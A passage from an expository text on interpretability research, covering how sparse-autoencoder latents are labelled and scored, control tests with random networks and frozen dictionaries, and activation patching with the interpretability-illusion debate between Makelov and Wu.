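In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models for that task. They added a latent's decoder direction to the activations for a fixed prompt and trained the later layers to produce the latent's label. The training labels came from Neuronpedia, after a language model had filtered out the poor ones. The trained verbalizer can label new latents without running a corpus through the model. The best version was a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained on 48,000 labels. A language model judged that this version's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of latents on three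 test sets, compared with less than 3% before training.

Agreement is an imperfect measure, because the Neuronpedia labels came from activating excerpts and may share the problems of the standard procedure. In some cases the verbalizer's label looks better. Neuronpedia described one latent as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer labeled it "forever", the most active token in every excerpt. But the verbalizer receives only the decoder direction, and the encoder vector determines when the latent is active. The verbalizer also produces fluent labels for directions that the SAE never uses. When Meng and colleagues reversed the direction for "lessons learned", the verbalizer labeled it "lesson plan". An SAE latent is never negative, so no excerpts could confirm or refute that label.

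### Other languages and scripts

A label such as "political leaders" doesn't specify a language, so readers will assume it applies in every language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this assumption with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one script into the other without changing a word.

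Karne selected latents in Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content rather than form. The table shows how often these latents were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | Reworded English | Russian | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
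| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Every latent had to be active in both English and Russian to be selected, so the gap between these languages and Serbian is probably somewhat exaggerated. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. In layer 53, latents were inactive on Cyrillic about 1.35 times as often as on Latin, although the words and their meaning were the same. Karne measured activity only on the last token of each sentence and may have missed latents that were active earlier, but this applies to both scripts. Labels from a second language model produced nearly the same ratios.

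This is probably because the network had seen less Serbian in training, especially in Cyrillic. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of pages in a large web archive, while Serbian is the main language of less than 0.3%. Karne did not test this explanation directly.

For pairs of sentences, Karne divided the number of latents active on both by the number active on at least one. This ratio averaged 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many latents therefore respond to meaning across languages, though any one of them may be inactive on text that fits its label.

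In layer 53, for example, a latent labelled "political leaders" was active on a sentence about the Chinese leader Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The label may be too broad, and the latent may stand for political leaders only in the kinds of text that were common in training. Or the label may be correct, and the latent should have been active on this sentence but wasn't. As with the unit for plural nouns, the activations alone don't show which is true. Karne also suggests that a more general latent may be active instead in such cases, which one could check by looking at the other active latents.

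## Scoring a description and checking the score against controls

Researchers usually score a label. The meaning of a score such as 83.8% or 97.5% depends on the texts in the test, what counts as a correct answer, and how well a worthless label would have scored on the same texts.

### Four scoring tasks

Most methods give the label to a *judge*, usually a language model, which does not see the unit's activations. The judge has to work from the label alone, and software compares its answers with what the unit did. There are four common tasks:

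- *Detection*: the judge reads whole excerpts and decides which of them activate the unit.
- *Fuzzing*: the judge reads excerpts in which some tokens carry marks, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Only some of the marks are on tokens that activate the unit.
- *Simulation*: the judge predicts how active the unit is on every token.
- *Generation*: the judge writes new texts that fit the label, and the score is the share of them that activate the unit.

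If the label is "idioms" and the sentence is "She was over the moon about it", the judge should accept the sentence in detection. In fuzzing, it should accept the sentence if "over the moon" is marked and reject it if "about it" is marked. In simulation, it should predict high values for "over the moon" and values near zero elsewhere.

Simulation came first, in the 2023 OpenAI study that used GPT-4 to label neurons. Its score is the correlation between the actual activations a and the predictions p over all tokens i:

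r = Σ (a_i − ā)(p_i − p̄) / √( Σ (a_i − ā)² · Σ (p_i − p̄)² ),

where ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Predicting a value for every token is expensive, so EleutherAI introduced detection and fuzzing as cheaper alternatives. Researchers report those results as accuracy or as *AUROC*, the probability that the judge rates a random positive item above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 on AUROC.

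### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a small example to compare metrics. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the two dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". Three metrics compare the pictures that activate the neuron with the pictures that fit a label:

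- *Recall* is the share of the activating pictures that fit the label.
- *Precision* is the share of the fitting pictures that activate the neuron.
- *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of pictures that do both, divided by the number that do at least one. Network Dissection used the same measure for regions of a picture.

| Label | Pictures that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
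| pet | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| dog | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Recall is perfect for "animal", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Recall therefore can't reveal that a label is too broad. Precision is perfect for "dog", because the neuron is active on every dog, so it can't reveal that a label is too narrow. IoU and the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, are perfect only for "pet". The F1 score is 0.67 for "animal" and 0.8 for "dog".

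Some common ways of checking labels miss errors because they mainly measure either recall or precision. Looking only at a unit's strongest excerpts and asking whether the label fits them measures recall. Generation scoring, in which a judge writes text to match the label, is closer to measuring precision. If a neuron that responds to pets is labelled "dog", the judge would write about dogs and the neuron would respond every time, so the test would not reveal that it also responds to cats.

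Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two faults into tests of the metrics. Both tests start with a correct label and the list of inputs that fit it. The *missing-labels test* removes each input from the list with probability one half, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The *extra-labels test* adds random other inputs until the list is about twice as long, to imitate a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases, and they counted any drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a fall.

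A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. It had to meet this threshold both for real neurons from vision and language models and for idealised neurons that match a concept exactly. The table shows how often the score fell for real neurons.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
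| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Correlation on strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

Of the 18 metrics tested, only the last five in the table passed. Most of the failures involved rare concepts. When a concept is rare, most inputs neither fit the label nor activate the unit, so a metric that counts all of these inputs as correct hardly changes when the label becomes twice as broad.

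A balanced detection test hides the same problem. For example, a latent might be active in 1% of excerpts but tested on 50 active and 50 inactive ones. If the judge accepts 45 of the active excerpts and 1 of the inactive ones, its accuracy is 94%. At the same rates, in an ordinary sample of 10,000 excerpts, the judge would accept 90 of the 100 active excerpts and 198 of the 9,900 inactive ones. The latent would then be active in only 90 of the 288 accepted excerpts, or 31%. The label may therefore be much too broad despite its score, or it may be fine, because one mistake in 50 excerpts is too little data to estimate how often the judge would wrongly accept an inactive one.

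OpenAI's original simulation test had a similar weakness, because it combined the excerpts with the strongest activations with random ones. Correlation passes both of Oikarinen's tests on a representative sample, but it fails the extra-labels test when half the inputs come from the top of the activation range. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why other researchers found low F1 scores for neuron labels that had scored very well in simulation.

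They regard passing as a minimum requirement. They also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and measured how reliably each metric ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 and IoU both scored 0.81, and recall scored 0.67. Correlation on strongest and random inputs scored 0.66.

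### Whether the latent responds to new examples

When an SAE latent is inactive on a text that fits its label, as the "political leaders" latent was on Cyrillic Serbian, the problem may be with the label or with the latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) removes the label from the test to separate these possibilities. It defines *sensitivity* as the probability that a latent is active on texts similar to those that already activate it. This resembles precision in the pet example, with "similar to the known examples" in place of "fits the label".

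The researchers collected 15 activating excerpts for each latent, ten from the top of its range, and asked GPT-4.1-mini for ten new texts of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. The researchers had tried adding an automatically generated label to the instructions, but the new texts then activated the latent less often. They attribute this to overly general labels, a fault that balanced detection tests tend to miss.

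The main experiment used an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. Most latents had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those to no more than a fifth. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability score was only 0.24.

Some generated texts might have failed to activate a latent because they were bad examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed people some known activating excerpts together with one further text, without revealing where it came from. People judged 79% of 62 such generated texts indistinguishable from the known excerpts, compared with 83% of real activating excerpts. So most of these texts were good examples by human standards.

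About 6% of high-scoring latents therefore had a sensitivity of one half or less, but this figure comes from a selected group. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were rarely active or that stopped responding to shortened versions of the original excerpts. This removed 79% of the latents they sampled from the million-latent SAE and, they suspect, favoured simpler ones.

They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger. Absorption is also more common in larger dictionaries and would contribute to this decline. A larger SAE can thus reconstruct activations better even though its latents are less reliable detectors.

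Sensitivity still depends on a judgment about which examples are similar. A language model might offer "sheep" as a new example after "dogs" and "tables", but a latent for nouns ending in s would correctly stay inactive. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from EleutherAI, extends the approach of leaving out written labels to scoring the interpretability of latents, and compares the scores with human ratings.

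### Labels that many latents share

A label that correctly describes one latent can fit a hundred others just as well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this *descriptive collision*, the reverse of polysemanticity, because several units share one label.

McCann reanalysed a published collection of 722 latents from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia 70M. Experts had labelled these latents by hand for a study of circuits, using only 235 different labels. McCann found that 82.1% of the latents shared their label with at least one other, and 40.3% shared it with at least nine others. The three most common labels were "plural nouns" (101 latents), "plural animate nouns" (36) and "promotes singular verbs" (25).

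One way to measure the loss is to ask how far a label narrows down the choice of latent. Singling out one of 722 equally likely latents takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. If n_a latents carry the label a, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n_a bits to find the right one. The average over all 722 latents is

H = Σ (n_a / 722) · log₂ n_a = 2.85 bits,

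where the sum runs over the different labels. The labels therefore provide 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70%. What remains is equivalent to a choice between about seven latents. For "plural nouns" it is a choice between 101.

Detection scores do not reveal any of this. If two latents are active on the same texts and have the same label, they get the same detection score, and that score can be very high. McCann therefore proposes a *discrimination score*, which tests a label against the latents most similar to the one it describes. For a latent f and a similar latent g, let t⁺ be a text on which only f is active and t⁻ a text on which only g is active. The judge reads f's label and estimates the probability J(t) that f is active on each text. The score is

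S(f) = the average, over similar latents g, of the share of text pairs with J(t⁺) > J(t⁻).

For example, the experts noted that one "plural nouns" latent responded in algebra and another in scientific contexts. The label "plural nouns" gives the judge no reason to prefer one latent's texts to the other's, so it would score about 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" could score close to 1.

McCann has not yet run this test. If two latents are active on exactly the same texts, their detection scores must be equal, but this test's score is undefined because there is no t⁺ or t⁻ to compare. With eight similar latents and four pairs of texts for each, the test also takes about 32 times as much computation as detection.

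McCann's alternative, which takes less work, divides the detection score by the number of latents that share the label. If 101 latents share the label "plural nouns", a detection score of 0.95 would become about 0.009. This correction depends too much on wording. Renaming one latent "nouns in the plural" would restore its score to 0.95. The correction also misses some real overlaps, since it counts "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels.

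Many of the collisions in the collection would not confuse anyone, because researchers who look up a latent know which model and layer it comes from. A Gemma latent and a Pythia latent can share a label without harm. McCann writes that "plural nouns" spans 18 layers, but the 18 are combinations of a layer and a component, such as an MLP, so the label may span fewer layers.

However, mixing models and layers does not account for the whole effect. On average, each of these 18 combinations has five or six "plural nouns" latents. All ten latents labelled "she" come from a single combination, as do all nine labelled "promotes plural verb forms". The labels also leave some uncertainty within each model, providing 61.8% of the necessary information for Gemma and 80.9% for Pythia.

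McCann gives the size of the collection as 722 latents, but the 470 for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, less one duplicate, add up to 746. The missing 24 are too few to change the overall result, although the exact percentages may be slightly off. The choice of latents matters more, because many of the labels concern singular and plural, and McCann attributes Gemma's higher rate of collision largely to this concentration. The 82.1% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often randomly chosen latents would collide.

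McCann expects automated labels to collide even more often but has not tested this. They could collide less, because the experts' labels averaged only three words and language models often write longer ones. Labels that collide can still be true, since several latents may all respond to plural nouns. Whether those latents amount to one concept is a separate question.

### Random networks and frozen dictionaries

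Another way to check a score is to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, and in others they kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input and output, and replaced only the other weights. They also used saved copies of the models from before training. They trained SAEs on each version, had a language model label 100 latents per SAE, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

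In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Detection gave similar results. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control, which gave the trained network a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

It is not so strange that a random network yields latents that are easy to label, because such a network still passes on information about its input. If an activation vector is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

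Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE may still recover it. A transformer also has nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that a small random MLP can preserve or even increase this kind of sparsity. They leave open which effect explains their results. In either case, a latent in a random network might respond only to the token "dog", in which case the label "the word 'dog'" would be true and its high score would be justified.

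To look for a difference that the scores had missed, they measured how many different tokens activate each latent. Let p_t be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on the token t. The *entropy* of the latent is

−Σ p_t log₂ p_t,

which is 0 if it responds to a single token and 3 if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Heap and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the latents of trained networks are more abstract.

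The study shows that a high average label score does not by itself show that an SAE has found something the network learned. It does not show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and it explicitly says it does not claim this. It also cites earlier work in which label scores did distinguish trained from random single-layer networks, and in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

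Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network as it was and restricted the SAE. Their main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- *Frozen decoder*: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
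- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder vectors stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The paper's summary reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for the fully trained ones. The score is accuracy in a detection test with 50 active and 50 inactive excerpts. The 0.87 applies only to the soft-frozen decoder, for which the results section gives 0.88. It comes from 200 latents in a single training run.

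This comparison is weaker than it sounds because a label describes when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder was free to learn. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The soft-frozen decoder was also not entirely random. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. In 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to a given random vector, so training could have turned each latent's decoder vector substantially towards a feature.

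The frozen SAEs also did fairly well on other measures. A sparse probe limited to one latent predicted concepts such as positive sentiment with an average accuracy of 0.72 on the fully trained SAE and 0.69 on the best restricted one, which had completely random directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correspond to a concept by chance. The fully trained SAEs were still significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and explained significantly more variance in all 30, so the paper's word for these results, "match", is too strong.

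The same study has clearer evidence from artificial data, where the correct features are known. The researchers created 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while TopK SAEs recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a related type, recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well while missing nearly all the correct features, even when another SAE can find them.

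Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. The label scores support only the criticism. An SAE with restricted directions can score 0.88, but individual latents in a fully trained SAE may still have accurate labels and correspond to features of the network.

### Differences between scoring pipelines

A label score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the latent. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the scoring procedure and the type of SAE for two language models. The procedure accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did on all four metrics. Detection was the most stable metric, and fuzzing was unreliable in every condition. Changing the corpus or the choice of excerpts could change the ranking of the best latents even when average scores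 stayed steady.

If two papers report different average scores for two types of SAE, the difference may therefore come from their pipelines. SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, is meant to make such comparisons fairer. But Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two SAEBench metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed several checks at their usual settings, and advises against using them to evaluate SAEs.

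Sometimes the layout of the test reveals the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents in GPT-2. The activating excerpts were 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of them had the strongest activation on the ninth token. Chen tested a rule that accepts an excerpt whenever its ninth token is marked and ignores the label and the text. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative items, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had served as judges.

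Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software, and part of that reconstruction is uncertain. If the marks on inactive excerpts were at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the judges. But a rule that only counts the marks does not depend on their positions, and it scored 0.969.

These rules show that a high score was possible without the label, but they don't show that the judges ignored it. In the few cases where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, the judges rarely made the same mistake. Chen also compared one judge's simulation scores on the stored excerpts with its scores on excerpts cut at random positions. Scores were higher on the stored excerpts, but the latents ranked in a broadly similar order (rank correlation 0.73).

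The best way to check whether a judge uses the label is to give it another latent's label. On the randomly cut excerpts, Chen's main judge, a commercial model called Jev, had a simulation score of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.194 and 0.019. These judges were clearly using the labels, though the correlations are modest. For fuzzing, Chen recommends marking inactive excerpts in the same pattern as active ones. Any rule based only on the marks would then have an expected balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5. Chen derived this result but did not build such a test.

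Chen also found that Delphi used the same random seed to choose excerpts for labelling and for testing. As a result, 10 of the 50 test excerpts for each latent had already been available to the model that wrote the label.

Some networks add a further complication. They have a few *massive activations*, which are far larger than the rest and often occur on the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it does badly on everything else. If a direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

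unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w).

For example, if w = 0.99 and 0.2% of the total variance is unexplained, 20% of the variance outside the dominant direction is unexplained. In one of Delisle and Tan's cases, SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Massive activations also distort rankings of which latents matter most. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the network's predictions worsened when they set each latent to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no close match in an SAE trained with another random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Each SAE represented the dominant direction with a different group of latents. This pattern held only at the top of the ranking. Over the whole dictionary, more important latents were slightly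 more likely to recur, which fits with the earlier finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents matter less.

The problem largely disappeared when Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred with another seed.

Delisle and Tan studied reconstruction and importance, but massive activations can also affect the evidence for labels. Chen recomputed latent activations on Neuronpedia's excerpts without the marker that normally opens a text, so the first real word received the massive activation. The median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.082 without the marker and 0.978 with it. Labels and scores produced without the marker would therefore be based on quite different activations.

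### An order for the tests

Several of these tests are hard to interpret unless others have come first, so it makes sense to run them in this order:

1. Check the test itself. Give the judge shuffled labels, and try simple rules that ignore the label. If either scores nearly as well as the real label, the score is not evidence for that label.
2. Repeat the scoring with different excerpts and, if possible, another corpus. This shows how large a difference between two labels has to be before it means anything.
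3. Score the label with a metric that falls for both broad and narrow labels, such as correlation or F1. For a rare latent, a representative sample may contain almost no activity. Researchers can then include extra active excerpts and weight the results by how common activity really is.
4. Generate new texts that resemble the activating excerpts and measure sensitivity. If the latent is often inactive on them, the label should mention the gaps or become narrower.
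5. Compare the latent with its closest neighbours. A label that fits all of them is acceptable for describing a group, but it needs more detail if the claim is about one latent in particular.
6. Run the same procedure on a random network and on partly frozen SAEs. Researchers can do this once for each network, and they need it when they want to claim that training produced the feature. The claim that a latent is active on plural nouns can be true without it.

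All six steps leave the network's computation alone, so testing whether the network uses the latent requires an intervention as well.

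## Testing by intervention whether the network uses the feature

A latent could be active on every plural noun and still not affect the network's output, because later layers might not use it. To test this, researchers change the latent while the network is running and measure the effect on the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that a feature predicts the sentiment of a text, that it is useful for steering sentiment, and that the network relies on it to classify sentiment. Only the third is about how the network normally works, and it is the hardest to establish.

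### Ablation, steering and patching

*Ablation* removes a unit's contribution by replacing its value with zero or an average. If researchers ablate a "plural noun" latent and the model starts to write "the dogs is", the latent was *necessary* for the correct verb in that text.

If *steering* the model with some multiple of the unit's direction makes it write "the dog are", then adding that multiple was *sufficient* to produce a plural verb in that text.

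*Activation patching* copies a unit's value from one run of the network into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries enough information to change the answer. Researchers tend to call the same operation an *interchange intervention* when they compare the result with the prediction of an algorithm.

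Patching mainly tests sufficiency. It also overwrites the component's original value, so if the model stops answering "Rome" without switching to "Paris", the component was probably needed for the original answer. Unlike steering, patching uses only values that the network produces on real inputs, although their combination with the other activations may be new.

All these results depend on the context. Ablating a unit may change nothing because a backup mechanism takes over, and a unit that is insufficient on its own may still contribute to the effect. For example, if a sentence begins by mentioning that Mary and John went shopping and continues with "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 completes it with "Mary". In such sentences, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to copy the other name. Wu, Geiger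 and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, tried to switch this position signal by patching a single direction. This never worked in any one head of layer 8, but in the layer's combined attention output it changed the answer as predicted in about 48% of cases.

In work reported in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a medical case and asked which further symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. When the researchers inhibited the features they had labelled as preeclampsia, the model suggested decreased appetite instead. This supports the label better than a change in output alone would, because the model still named a symptom, but no longer one that points to preeclampsia. If the intervention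 had only damaged the model, it might have written nonsense.

A result on one prompt does not show what would happen on others. Joshi and colleagues make this point about chatbots that refuse harmful requests. Suppose a user has tricked a model into complying, and researchers find a change in the activations that would have made it refuse. The finding holds for that prompt. If the change also causes refusals across a set of test prompts, it has an average effect under those conditions. Neither result shows that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against a new trick.

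### Keeping the reconstruction error

Interventions on SAE latents have an additional complication, because an SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly. The obvious way to ablate a latent is to encode the activations h as a list of latents z, set one latent to zero to get z′, and give the network the decoded result b + Dz′. But this also removes everything that the SAE failed to capture, which is the error

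e = h − (b + Dz).

The remedy is to add the error back:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z).

The last form shows that the edit changes the activations only through the change in the latents. If z′ = z, the activations stay the same, as they should.

Suppose the activations are (0.3, 1) and the output equals the first number. An SAE with b = 0 has one active latent, with direction (0, 1) and value 1, so it reconstructs (0, 1) and leaves an error of (0.3, 0). If researchers set the latent to zero and discard the error, the activations become (0, 0) and the output falls from 0.3 to 0. This drop comes entirely from discarding the error, but it could be mistaken for an effect of the latent. If they keep the error, the activations become (0.3, 0) and the output stays at 0.3, which is the correct result because the output does not depend on this latent.

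Even when the error is kept, ablating one latent can make a concept look less important than it is, because part of the concept may remain in the error or, after splitting or absorption, in other latents. Ablating an absorbing latent can instead overstate a concept's importance, because it removes other information too. For example, zeroing the latent for "short" also removes the information that the word starts with S, so the effect cannot be attributed to either property alone.

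An edit can also produce activations that never occur naturally, for instance by making a latent far too strong or activating two latents that are never active together. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the edit with a random one of equal size, trying several strengths, setting the latent to values it takes on real texts, and measuring effects on unrelated tasks. If performance on unrelated tasks also drops, the intervention is less specific than claimed, though its effect on the original task may still be real.

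### The patching illusion

A patch can change the output just as the label predicts even though the network makes no use of the patched direction. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Suppose that a layer has two neurons,

h = (concept, dormant).

The first is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on every text, and the output equals its value, so the output is 0 for both plural and singular nouns.

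Now patch from the plural activations (1, 0) into the singular ones (−1, 0) along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The patch replaces only the part of the activations that lies along v:

h_patched = h_singular + (v·h_plural − v·h_singular) v.

The dot products are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so their difference is √2, and √2 times v is (1, 1). The result is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1. Patching either neuron alone would not have changed the output, because later layers do not use the first and the second is 0 in both texts. Patching along the diagonal direction uses a difference in the first neuron to change the second, which creates a route from the concept to the output that the network was not using.

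In practice the output usually does depend on the concept by some other route, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into three neurons, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is therefore x, and the signal travels through the third neuron. Take x = 1 and patch from a run with x = 5:

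- Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5.
- Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell these patches apart.

Large networks can contain many such directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method that finds directions by training, to look for the position signal in the sentences about Mary and John. As *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes it, DAS rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and uses gradient descent to find the rotation for which the swaps best produce the desired outputs.

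They trained one direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to play no significant part in this task, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched each direction, then patched it again without its *disconnected* part, which has no effect on later computation. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and wrong names, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction of 0% leaves the difference unchanged, and one above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

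| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. Both results fit the illusion. No direction in the residual stream is completely disconnected from the output, so the researchers approximated that part as whatever the three main name-copying heads do not use. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without it. The researchers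 also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so that the MLP contained nothing learned, and still found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect.

The same problem affects attempts to edit facts. A method called ROME changes a model's output about a subject by slightly modifying one MLP's weights. Earlier work found that such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention along one direction can often approximate a ROME edit. Without the disconnected part, these interventions had almost no effect. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model had stored the fact.

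### The reply and the safeguards

Wu and colleagues accept the geometry but reject the word "illusion". Activations vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, since nothing forces earlier layers to avoid them. A genuine feature's direction will often include some of this variation, so it too may lose part of its effect when researchers remove the component that the next layer ignores.

They illustrate this with the three-neuron network, where the third neuron clearly carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so even the genuine direction would look illusory by Makelov's test.

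However, this result depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues use the short vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), while Makelov's method patches along the line through it, which amounts to stretching the vector to length one. The output is then 5, and nothing is lost. According to a footnote in the reply, stretching would make the loss larger, which is wrong for this network. But Makelov's method also gives 5 for the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so the example doesn't vindicate his test. The network outputs only one number, so the connected parts of both directions lie on the same line, and the test cannot distinguish them.

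Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this small network because rotating its three axes would turn the illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. They argue that a real transformer is different because the rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the experimental evidence. Patching the MLP direction switched the name in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of these tasks, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a large reduction in preference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. This is a fair warning about the measure, but it does not apply here, because GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction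 in that preference leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1. The patch had a substantial effect, but it was rarely large enough to change the answer.

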